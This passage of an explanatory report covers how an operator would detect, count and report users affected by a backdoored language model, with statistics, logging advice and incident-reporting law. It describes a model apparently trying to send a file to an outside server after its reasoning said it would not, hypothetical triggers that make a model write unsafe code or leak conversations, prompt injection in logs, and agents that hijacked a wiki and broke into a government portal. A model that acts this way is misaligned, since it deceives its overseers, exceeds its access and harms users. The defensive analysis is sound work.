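The closest public case to a learned backdoor in a widely used model is from October 2026, and researchers disagree about what it was. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, by the Canadian AI company Cohere, reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing during a security test. Cohere had asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, and the model had indicated in its reasoning that it would not do such a thing, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

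Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions and could not tell whether it was deliberate or left over from training. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that outside researchers thought it was more likely left over from training. If Alibaba trained the model in practice environments that routinely saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to do this by default. The researchers also objected that Cohere's method of investigating the cause steered the model towards the behaviour, because Cohere gave it the beginning of a network command and let it fill in the address.

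Cohere answered that the first attempt had happened without such prompting, and it published its raw logs and a script to reproduce the result. A sceptic who studied them agreed that the model invents suspicious addresses but found no confirmation that Alibaba had planted a backdoor, according to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*. Cohere also sells models that compete with Alibaba's. This evidence does not establish that the model contains a backdoor.

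An operator already serving the model would still have had to act. At Cohere's upper figure, and assuming one action per request, a service with the invented company's 20 million daily requests could see up to 200 attempts a day. Blocking outbound connections to unapproved servers would stop them whatever the cause. Waiting for the developer to answer would have been a poor plan. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Alibaba had not commented by 27 October. By then, the model had been downloaded more than three million times, and others had published many compressed versions. The reports describe no operator that rolled the model back or counted the users it had served.

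### Planning a backdoor rollback from these cases

The dated cases differ widely in how long a fault stayed in service.

| Fault | Part of the service | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Model weights | 24 April 2025 | 28 to 29 April | 4 to 5 days |
| Claude misrouting | Request routing | 5 August 2025 | 4 to 18 September | 30 to 44 days |
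| Claude stray characters | Server settings | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude compiler fault, Haiku 3.5 | Code that picks the next word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 days |
| Claude Code reasoning effort | Default setting | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code lost reasoning | Conversation handling | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code short answers | System prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |
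| Grok antisemitic replies | Instructions to the model | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 16 hours |

Anthropic's postmortem gives two dates, 25 August and 26 August, for the code change behind the compiler fault. For the invented company, a one-day error in the exposure window would add or remove 20 million requests.

Noticing the fault and finding its cause usually took most of the time, and users' complaints shortened both considerably. Anthropic thanks users who sent specific, reproducible examples. A backdoor with a rare trigger would produce few complaints, so these figures probably underestimate how long an operator would take to notice one. They are a better guide to what happens afterwards, because replacing a model on thousands of servers is the same job whatever is wrong with it.

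Based on OpenAI's timetable, the invented company should plan for replacement to take a full day instead of an afternoon. This is one case from a much larger service, so a smaller company might be faster. But OpenAI could keep its faulty model running with a new prompt in the meantime. If version 7 stayed in service while its share of the traffic fell steadily to zero over 24 hours, it would answer another 10 million requests. To avoid that, the company would have to keep code writing switched off for the whole day.

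Anthropic's fix took 12 to 14 days to reach every platform after its first deployment. That would be far too long to leave a backdoored model running. An operator that sells through other companies' clouds needs a way to switch off a version there immediately, even if the replacement arrives later.

An attacker who still has access can also put a backdoor back after it is removed, whereas an accidental bug returns only if someone reintroduces it by mistake. AWS replaced the credentials before it released the clean version. The cases are much less useful to the invented company for counting users. The closest to a published count is Anthropic's figure of about 30% of active Claude Code users, which can't be converted to a number of people because Anthropic did not give the total.

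## Calculating how many users were affected

To turn a percentage of users into a number of people, an operator needs the total number of users during the exposure window. For the invented company, that window began with the release of version 6. It lasted 21 days and included 420 million requests from 5 million distinct users. If the company had counted from version 7 alone, it would have missed 57% of the requests that a compromised version answered.

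Far fewer than 5 million users will have received the payload, and the company has to estimate how many from the prompts and answers it kept. The formulas come from medicine, content moderation and language model testing. They apply to any rare event, so they should also work for a learned backdoor. But no operator has published real inputs for them, and the figures in the example are invented.

### Exposed users

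The company counts exposed users by listing every account with at least one request that version 6 or 7 answered, then removing repeats. Adding up the daily totals would count most users more than once. Two million users a day for 21 days adds up to 42 million, but the average user appears on 8.4 of those days, so the actual number of users is 5 million.

If each request record includes the model version, the company can count affected users correctly even during the rollout and rollback, when some servers ran a compromised version and others did not. If it has only the release dates, it has to include everyone who used the assistant on those days, which overstates the number but is safer than understating it.

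An account may serve several people. If 100,000 of the 5 million accounts belong to teams averaging six people, about 5.5 million people were exposed, minus duplicates for people with two accounts. Resellers cause larger errors, since a reseller's product might send requests from 50,000 customers through a single account. The operator has to ask each reseller for its own count. It should not apply the rate from its own platform to a reseller's users, because the share of requests that Anthropic misrouted in 2025 differed greatly between cloud platforms.

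### Searching the logs for a known trigger

Investigators search for the trigger string and every variant that activated the backdoor in the isolated copy of the model, since an inexact match can be enough. They need to search everything the model read, including attached files, retrieved documents and earlier messages. With a coding assistant, the string may be in a project file that the user never opened.

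A search can also miss cases because it leaves out relevant records. In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, and found three. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first scan had left out, from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission only while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

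Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, slightly more than the number of requests in the invented window. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. So a search on this scale is possible, at least for a large AI company searching its own test records rather than customers' conversations.

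Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that the scan's recall (the share of incidents it can find) is high. A scan with 47% recall would still find all four about 5% of the time. The known incidents may also have been the easiest to spot.

The invented company has text logs for 60% of its users, or 3 million people. The logs of 900 of them contain the string or one of its variants.

### Confirming the matches

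A match shows that the trigger reached the model, but the backdoor may not have activated if the user didn't ask for code or the trigger variant was too weak. To find out, investigators should check the stored answer for the specific flaw that the backdoor inserts, not just any unsafe code, which clean models also write. In the example, they find that flaw in the stored answers to 630 of the 900 users.

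If the company had kept only the prompts, it would have to replay them. In the earlier tests, version 7 wrote unsafe code for about 90% of prompts with the string and 10% of prompts without it. If the reviewing software can recognise only unsafe code in general, a single replay would miss about 10% of the working triggers and wrongly confirm about 10% of the other matches. Running each prompt five times and requiring unsafe code in at least three runs would confirm 99% of the working triggers and fewer than 1% of the other matches.

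Those percentages assume that all prompts behave alike and that the runs are independent. But some prompts lead almost any model to write unsafe code, so investigators should also replay each prompt with the trigger removed. They need to restore the rest of the original input, including retrieved documents and the date. If the assistant can use tools, investigators should replace them with mock tools, because a replay with real ones could repeat the damage.

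Even a careful replay shows only what the model would probably have written, which may differ from what the user received. The company should therefore report users confirmed by replay separately from those confirmed by stored answers.

### Correcting for what the search missed

The 630 confirmed users are a floor. To estimate the total, the company divides by the two shares that limit the search:

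T = C / (s × c)

T is the number of triggered users, C the number confirmed, s the search's recall, and c the share of users whose text the company logged. To measure recall, one team can plant test prompts in a copy of the logs and see how many another team's search finds. Suppose it finds 180 of 200, or 90%. Then

T = 630 / (0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 1,170

Dividing by the recall of 0.9 gives 700 triggered users among those with logs. Dividing again by 0.6, the share of users with logs, applies the same rate to everyone else and gives a total of about 1,170. Because the recall comes from a test with 200 prompts, it could reasonably be anywhere from 85% to 93%, but that range moves the total only between about 1,130 and 1,240.

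The choice of test prompts could cause a larger error. The team can plant only variants it knows about, so the search will probably do worse on real prompts than on planted ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem for harmful posts on online platforms. If the detector is less accurate on some kinds of content than others, error rates from a test set chosen for convenience give the wrong correction. The remedy is to measure error rates on a random subsample of the material under study, but with a trigger this rare, a subsample of ordinary size would contain no real cases to test on.

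The units also differ, because the planted prompts measure how often the search finds a request, while the company is counting users. Someone who used the trigger several times had several chances to appear in the results. If the search found all such people, the correction for recall would be unnecessary and the estimate would be 630 / 0.6, or 1,050. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns of a similar mismatch in its own figures, which combine a recall for types of fault with a rate for single turns of conversation, and treats the result as an indication of scale rather than a measurement.

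### Customers whose text is not in the logs

The estimate of 1,170 assumes that users without text logs encountered the trigger as often as other users. That could be badly wrong, because customers who pay for their text not to be stored are often banks, hospitals and government bodies, and an attacker might have chosen a trigger that appears mainly in their code.

If r is the trigger rate among users without logs, relative to the rate among users with logs, the formula becomes

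T = (C / s) × [1 + r(1 − c) / c]

| Trigger rate among users without logs, compared with the others | Triggered users in total |
|---|---|
| Zero | 700 |
| The same | 1,170 |
| 5 times as high | 3,030 |
| 10 times as high | 5,370 |
| 50 times as high | 24,030 |

The company cannot determine from its text logs which row is right, even by searching them more thoroughly. It can look for clues in the trigger. A string from a banking program would suggest a high r, while a meaningless string would be little help. The company can also compare types of customer within the logs. If requests from banks that allow logging match the trigger far more often than requests from hobbyists do, requests from banks that forbid logging probably do too.

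Better evidence has to come from the customers. The company could give them a small program that searches their records and code for the trigger and the flaw, and reports only yes or no. A random sample of these customers would be enough to estimate r roughly, though those who agree to help may differ from those who refuse.

### Sampling when the trigger is unknown

The company has no string to search for before anyone has found the trigger, or when it suspects a second one, but it can still review a random sample of answers for the payload. Suppose it reviews 300,000 answers and finds the payload in none of them.

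That doesn't mean the true number is zero. If the payload appears in a share p of requests, the chance that n random requests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. For the company,

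upper bound = 3 / 300,000 × 420 million = 4,200 requests

With 95% confidence, the payload appeared in no more than 4,200 requests during the window, provided the reviewers recognise it every time and the sample covers the whole window. If the sample comes only from the text logs, and these hold 60% of the requests, the bound is 2,520 of the logged requests. It does not cover the other 40%, where the rate could be higher.

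A sample of 300,000 answers could easily have missed the known backdoor. If each of the 1,170 triggered users received the payload once, the sample would contain 0.84 payloads on average and none 43% of the time. To bring the bound down to 100 requests, the company would have to review 3 × 420 million / 100, or 12.6 million answers. At a minute each, that is more than a century of full-time work for one person, so software has to do nearly all of the review.

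Detection software misses some cases, so the company divides the bound by the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of payloads it recognises. A sensitivity of 80% raises the bound from 4,200 to 5,250, and one of 20% raises it to 21,000. A sensitivity of 20% is realistic. In *Catching One in Five*, a language model checking a live transaction assistant had a recall of about 20% for types of fault, and in one set of conversations it flagged no faults. The company has to correct the bound rather than the estimate, because an estimate of zero divided by any sensitivity is still zero. If nobody knows what the payload looks like, the sensitivity could be close to zero, and the sample can't be used to set a bound.

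A detector might look for triggered prompts instead of bad answers. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. It attaches the user's prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, samples several answers, and measures how much the prompt changed them. Its average AUROC was above 99.6% in tests on Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5 models. The method may not work on the invented backdoor, which could make the model write unsafe code without affecting its refusals. Checking the whole window would also take a lot of compute, since ten short answers per request adds up to 4.2 billion answers.

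### False alarms

Detectors also flag harmless answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the relationship between the flagged share f and the true share θ:

f = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Here q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, the share of harmless answers that the detector correctly leaves alone. Solving for θ gives a correction that the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

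θ = (f + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags 330 of the 300,000 answers. The formula gives θ = 0.0001 / 0.799 ≈ 0.000125, which corresponds to about 52,600 requests in the window. But if the actual specificity is 99.89%, the estimate is zero. To measure specificity to within a hundredth of a percentage point, the company would need about 384,000 answers that it already knows are harmless.

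*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same correction, adds a confidence interval that allows for errors in measuring the detector, and proposes a way to choose test examples that shortens the interval. That is useful when the fault is fairly common. For a fault this rare, having people check all 330 flagged answers is better, and takes about 28 hours at five minutes each. This removes the false alarms, so the count needs correcting only for the detector's sensitivity.

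OpenAI faced the same difficulty when it estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency. In a footnote, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the difficulty to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Reviewing suspicious requests first can find a payload sooner. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* gives riskier items a higher chance of selection, then weights each selected item by the inverse of that chance to keep the estimate valid. The method is less helpful if the company finds nothing. If it reviews 150,000 requests from the most suspicious 1% and 150,000 from the rest without finding a payload, the upper bound is 84 requests for the suspicious group but about 8,300 for the rest.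 The second figure is roughly twice the bound that a simple random sample of the same total size would give for the whole window.

### Converting requests to users

A rate per request is not a rate per user. If each request has the same independent chance p of containing a working trigger, a user who sends k requests triggers the backdoor at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the invented case, k averages 84 over the window. Real users rarely behave so evenly. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) puts weekly use at 18 billion messages from 700 million users, or about 26 each. If messages were independent, 0.26% of users would have shown such signs, nearly four times OpenAI's estimate. For emotional reliance on ChatGPT, the formula gives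 0.78%, while OpenAI's estimate was 0.15%. People in distress evidently send several such messages each, though the exact ratios are uncertain because the usage figures are a few months older than the estimates and OpenAI says its estimates may change materially.

Triggers are likely to cluster in the same way. Once a trigger string is in a conversation, the model processes it again at every turn. A string in a project file affects everyone who works on the project, often many times a day. If only some servers run the compromised version, sticky routing keeps sending the same users to them. An attacker may also have targeted one group from the start. The table compares a case where requests are independent with one where affected users trigger the backdoor in half of their requests, or 42 times each.

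| Share of requests with a working trigger | Triggered requests | Users, if requests are independent | Users, at 42 triggered requests each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,200 | 4,200 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 420,000 | 403,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.2 million | 2.85 million | 100,000 |

However the triggered requests are clustered among accounts, there cannot be more triggered accounts than triggered requests. The upper bound of 4,200 triggered requests is therefore also an upper bound on the number of triggered accounts.

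If the sample does contain payloads, the company can do better than assume a pattern. For each one, it looks through the rest of that user's history and counts the triggered requests, m. Then

U = (R / n) × Σ(1 / m)

The estimated number of triggered users, U, is R / n times the sum of 1/m over the payloads in the sample, where R is the number of requests in the window, n is the number sampled, and m is the number of triggered requests from the user each payload came from. Dividing by m corrects for the greater chance of sampling heavy users, since someone with 20 triggered requests is 20 times as likely to appear as someone with one. Suppose a sample of 12.6 million requests contains 30 payloads, 10 from users with one triggered request and 20 from users with 20 each. The sum is 10 + 20/20 = 11, and R / n is 33.3, so the estimate is about 370 users, although there were about 1,000 triggered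 requests.

The company could instead sample users and review everything they sent. Chatterji and colleagues sampled both ways, drawing one sample in proportion to message volume and another with up to six messages per user. Sampling users shows more directly how many people a common fault affects. A rare fault concentrated in a few heavy users is easier to find by sampling requests, because each of their requests is another chance to catch it.

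### Triggers that are not text

A text search can't find a trigger such as a date or the length of the input, but the affected requests may be easier to count. If the payload appeared only after midnight on a certain date, timestamps identify every request that could have received it. Three days at full traffic would be 60 million requests, and the company could sample those to estimate the share that received the payload. For a length trigger, the company can use each request's token count, which many systems keep for billing after they delete the text.

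When the trigger is a topic, affected users are harder to count, because the company needs a classifier to find the relevant conversations and then has to correct the count for those the classifier missed or wrongly flagged. A trigger condition written in the chat template is the easiest case if the company still has the inputs, because engineers can run that code on each input without running the model.

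### Deleted logs and privacy

Suppose the company deletes text after 14 days and discovers the backdoor on day 21 of version 6. It has lost the text from the first seven days, which is a third of the requests. If the trigger was equally common throughout, the company can multiply the number of triggered requests in the remaining logs by 1.5. The multiplier for users should be between 1 and 1.5, because many users from the first week came back later and are already counted. If the trigger spread gradually, perhaps through a popular code library, 1.5 would be too high for requests as well.

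Some users may be missing from the logs for other reasons. Chatterji and colleagues drew their main sample of ChatGPT messages from consumer plans. They excluded people who had opted out of training, people who said they were under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts. These exclusions were reasonable in a study of ordinary use, but a company that sampled from a similar table during a backdoor investigation would miss its business customers and perhaps the attacker's own banned account.

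Privacy rules can also prevent staff from reading existing conversations. Chatterji and colleagues worked around this by having software remove personal details and a language model classify the messages, so that the researchers saw only the resulting categories. An operator could search for triggers similarly, but nobody could then check the messages for classification errors. Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifier on public conversations, which may differ from private ones. Staff authorised to read the matches could therefore also check a small random sample of the remaining messages.

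CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI tools used to analyse evidence. A logged prompt may contain instructions meant for whatever model reads it next, so the model reviewing the logs should run without tools or network access.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend keeping enough evidence to reconstruct an incident without retaining unnecessary sensitive content, but standard formats for such evidence do not yet exist. The two aims conflict because deleting text protects users if the logs leak but makes it harder to tell them about a backdoor. CoSAI advises deciding on retention when designing the system. One option is to keep the full text briefly, then only the small fields, which can still be used to count exposed users and check for some non-text triggers.

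### The records that make a count possible

Most of the fields in this table come from CoSAI's list of what to log. The reseller and retention fields are not on that list, but the calculations above require them.

| Logged field | Use in the count |
|---|---|
| Time of the request | Setting the exposure window and finding date triggers |
| Account identity | Removing repeat users |
| Model version, ideally of the whole serving stack | Separating exposed requests from safe ones |
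| Prompt and retrieved documents | Searching for the trigger, and replay |
| Answer | Confirming the payload without replay |
| Token counts | Finding length triggers after text deletion |
| Tool calls and their details | Establishing what a triggered assistant did |
| Session identifier | Finding later turns that the trigger also affected |
| Reseller or platform | Identifying users whom the company cannot count itself |
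| Customer's retention setting | Calculating the share of users with text logs |

Logs of tool calls may be incomplete. Cai, Kim and Liu explain in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) that developers often fail to predict which software calls an investigator will need, or turn off full logging because of its cost or privacy risks. In their example, a research assistant gave a false answer because somebody had poisoned a document in its knowledge base. The log was enough to rule out other explanations, but it did not record which call had loaded the document, which left 1,518 possible calls in the program's code. Their analysis tool found the right one, but they designed it for applications with a fixed sequence of steps, not for agents that choose their own.

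### Harmed users

The logs seldom show what happened after a user received unsafe code. In the first days, the company can only multiply the estimated 1,170 triggered users by guessed rates. Suppose 20% to 60% of them kept the code, 10% to 50% of those put it where an attacker could reach it, and 1% to 20% of those were attacked. Multiplying by all the low rates gives less than one harmed user, and multiplying by all the high rates gives about 70.

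That range is too wide, because the three guesses are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the same criticism of combining several rule-of-three bounds, since each bound is pessimistic and together they are more pessimistic than the stated 5% level. If the three guesses are independent and each range covers 95% of the likely values on a logarithmic scale, the combined range is about 1 to 24 users.

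Checking real projects is better than refining the guesses. Suppose the company examines the projects of 200 randomly chosen users who triggered the backdoor and finds no sign of an attack. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that at most 1.5% of such users were harmed, or about 18 of the 1,170. This assumes that the examiners would notice an attack and that users who allow the examination are typical. The estimate also leaves out the users' customers.

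### Reporting a range

The company should give the confirmed number first, then the estimate and the assumption behind it, and then a higher figure that applies if the assumption is wrong. The figures for the invented case would be as follows.

| Group | Confirmed | Estimate | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 5 million accounts | 5.5 million people, excluding resellers' customers | Unknown until the resellers reply |
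| Triggered by the known string | 630 users | 1,170 users | 5,370, if users without logs met the trigger ten times as often |
| Triggered by something else | None | None available | 5,250 requests, if the detector has 80% sensitivity |
| Harmed | None | None available | 18 users, excluding their own customers |

The higher figures of 18 harmed users and 5,250 requests come from 95% bounds, but the 5,370 depends on a chosen scenario and has no probability attached, so adding them together would produce a number with no clear meaning. If the company reports the 1,170 as "1,130 to 1,240", it should explain that the range reflects only the test of the search's recall and that the missing logs could matter far more.

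An upper bound is a poor basis for planning. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using 95% bounds to be cautious can backfire when they go into further calculations. It recommends Bayesian estimates, which combine the sample with prior knowledge. These estimates depend on the starting assumption, and two common, supposedly neutral ones give expected totals of 1,400 and 700 requests for the clean sample of 300,000, compared with the bound of 4,200. Evidence such as the discovery that all 20 planted files contain the same string should make the company think a second trigger less likely. How much less is a judgement, so the company should publish any lower estimate with the reasons for it and the upper bound.

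The numbers will change as resellers reply and customers search their own records. Each published figure should include its date and the share of users whose logs the company could search, so readers can tell whether a later increase reflects newly found victims or a wider search.

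## Legal texts and cases on telling users and authorities

A company cannot wait for a final count of affected users before it tells anyone, even though the count may keep changing for weeks. Most legal deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, and the shortest is usually 24 hours. Lawmakers wrote these rules for leaks of personal data, insecure products and failures of the most powerful AI models. The company has to work out whether its backdoor fits any of these categories, which depends mainly on the payload and on how users access the model.

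### Personal data breaches

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a report only if the backdoor caused a personal data breach. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* defines this as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. A model that sends conversations to an outside server discloses personal data if they contain information about an identifiable person, but writing unsafe code does not in itself disclose anyone's data.

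Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, applies to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. It must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the controller takes longer than 72 hours, it must include reasons for the delay in the notification. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 also requires the controller to tell them without undue delay.

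Under these rules, the company is normally the controller for individual subscribers' data, but it is often a processor for a business customer's data, which it handles on the customer's behalf. A processor must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay, and the customer then decides whether to notify the authority. If the payload sent out conversations from a bank's developers, telling the bank late would delay the bank's own report.

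The 72-hour rule may change. The EU member states' negotiating position of 21 October 2026 would give companies 96 hours and require them to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament would start only after its members had agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. An operator planning in December 2026 should therefore still use the current 72-hour deadline and lower reporting threshold.

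### Software on the user's device

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products that contain software, whether or not personal data is involved. Its reporting duties, in Article 14, have applied since 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security, to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, according to TechInformed. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report later.

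The Act may not cover a hosted model. According to Heuking's (2026) summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, an application that users install is a product, but software that runs only on remote servers and that users reach through a browser is not. A remote service is covered if it supports the function of a product. If the invented assistant is an extension that programmers install in their editor, the extension is a product and the model on the company's servers is part of it. If the company offered the same model only on a website, it would not have to file a report under the Act. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to use it to interpret the Act consistently (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

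It is also debatable whether a backdoor that writes unsafe code is a severe incident. Article 14 includes incidents that can lead to malicious code in users' systems. A flaw that somebody planted for attackers to use arguably fits, but a company could reply that vulnerable code is not malicious until someone attacks it. Addleshaw Goddard notes that manufacturers can report voluntarily and suggests they consider doing so when unsure how to classify an event. Reporting voluntarily is the better choice for the invented company, since it takes only a few hours of work and failing to report could break the law.

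The duty also covers older products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. It depends on what the manufacturer knows, and Addleshaw Goddard adds that manufacturers don't have to search every past release for problems. But once the company learns that version 6 has the backdoor, it must include that version in its report, even if version 7 has already replaced it.

### Laws on AI models and essential services

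Article 55, one of two rules on serious incidents in the EU's AI Act, applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. It requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no numbered deadlines. The deadlines given by Fortune (2026), 15 days or two days for the most severe incidents, come from a voluntary code of practice. Fortune also reports that the European Commission had received such a report from OpenAI about a German wiki that the company's agents had hijacked.

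A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model rarely counts as the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat it as one only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training an adapter on tens of thousands of code files uses a tiny fraction of that. The developer of the base model may still have a duty under Article 55 if that model poses a systemic risk.

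Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, have 15 days to report most serious incidents and less time for the worst. On 29 June 2026 the EU adopted amendments that postpone the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The delay makes little difference to the invented company because a general coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system.

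NIS2, the EU directive on the security of essential and important services, may apply to a large hosted assistant, even if people use it only through a browser. The directive covers cloud providers above a certain size, and its preamble counts software as a service as a kind of cloud computing. Companies that qualify must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. They must also tell customers who may be affected by a significant threat how to protect themselves. Each member state has its own implementing law, so the company needs to check the rules where it is established.

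### United States

Every US state has a data breach law, but these laws generally cover narrower kinds of information than the GDPR. California's applies when an unauthorised person acquires certain unencrypted information, such as a name with a social security number, or an email address with the password to an online account. Since January 2026, companies have had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify affected Californians. The law would not cover a leaked conversation that only discussed a sorting algorithm, but it might if a developer had pasted a customer database into the conversation.

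California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training and requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Its definition of such an incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a flaw in a customer's login page would not qualify. The RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. SB 53 counts the operations used in both the original training and later fine-tuning, so an operator that fine-tunes an exceptionally large base model should take legal advice.

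### Two payloads, two sets of duties

The table applies these rules to the invented company as of December 2026, assuming that users install its assistant as an editor extension and that some live in the EU and others in California.

| Law | Payload writes unsafe code | Payload sends out conversations | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, notice to the authority | No | Yes, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness |
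| GDPR, notice to the people concerned | No | Yes, if the risk is high | Without undue delay |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably | Yes, in most cases | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |
| NIS2 | Possibly, if the company is covered | Probably, if the company is covered | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month |
| AI Act, Articles 55 and 73 | No | No | None for this company |
| California breach law | No | Yes, if the conversations contain listed information | 30 days from discovery |
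| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | None for this company |

Suppose the engineer reported the string at 9:00 on a Monday. If the payload is unsafe code, the company should send its early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act by 9:00 on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9:00 on Thursday. The company has no data breach to report, but a customer would have one if its online shop ran the code and an intruder used the flaw to copy the shop's order records. The shop would have 72 hours to notify the authority, and it might never connect the intrusion with the assistant unless the company had warned it.

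If the payload sends out conversations, the same product-security deadlines apply, and the company must also deal with the data-protection authority. European regulators consider a company aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If the company becomes reasonably certain from records of outbound connections at 15:00 on Monday, it must notify the authority by 15:00 on Thursday. Counting from 9:00 is safer because it avoids a later dispute about when the company became certain.

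The company will not have finished counting affected users by Thursday, but Article 33 allows it to supply information in phases. It can report the users confirmed so far and send the estimate when it is ready. The people concerned also include those mentioned in conversations, such as a colleague whose address was in a test file, and the company may have no way to contact them. If contacting people directly would take disproportionate effort, the GDPR permits a public communication that informs them equally effectively, as Perkins Coie explains. That exception would be hard to claim for subscribers, since the company already has their email addresses.

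### OpenAI's report on the Australian Medicare portal

The following case shows what can happen when a company waits for more information. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using documents tabled in parliament.

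| Date, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
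| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and several security bodies have been told |

OpenAI sent its email at least 29 days after making its internal record. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have expired on 15 August, and a 15-day deadline on 27 August, though neither applied to this report. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

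Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to gather more facts first. At the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that the response was "not good enough". He said OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

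Services Australia held much of the missing evidence in its own systems and could not start looking for it until it knew about the incident. Waiting for more facts delayed that search, although the desire for them is understandable and the eventual email was specific about what the agent had done and what it had apparently left alone. A backdoor that makes a model write unsafe code creates the same problem on a larger scale, because only users can search their projects, and they may keep building on the code until they are told.

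The company's choice of address caused another day and a half of delay. Writing to an official channel for reporting vulnerabilities was not obviously wrong, but a report this serious also warranted a phone call. An operator can prepare by keeping a tested list of emergency contacts at the relevant authorities, its resellers and its largest customers.

The case is a limited model for a backdoor because OpenAI had to inform an organisation its agent had entered, whereas the invented company has to inform its own users, most of whom received nothing harmful. An early notice can also give the wrong dates, as it would if the company blamed version 7 on the first morning. The company could avoid this by giving the widest period that the evidence has not ruled out and narrowing it later.

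Australia may make such reports compulsory. On 10 November, its government accepted a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which could cover misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting the recommendation did not create a duty to report or set a start date.

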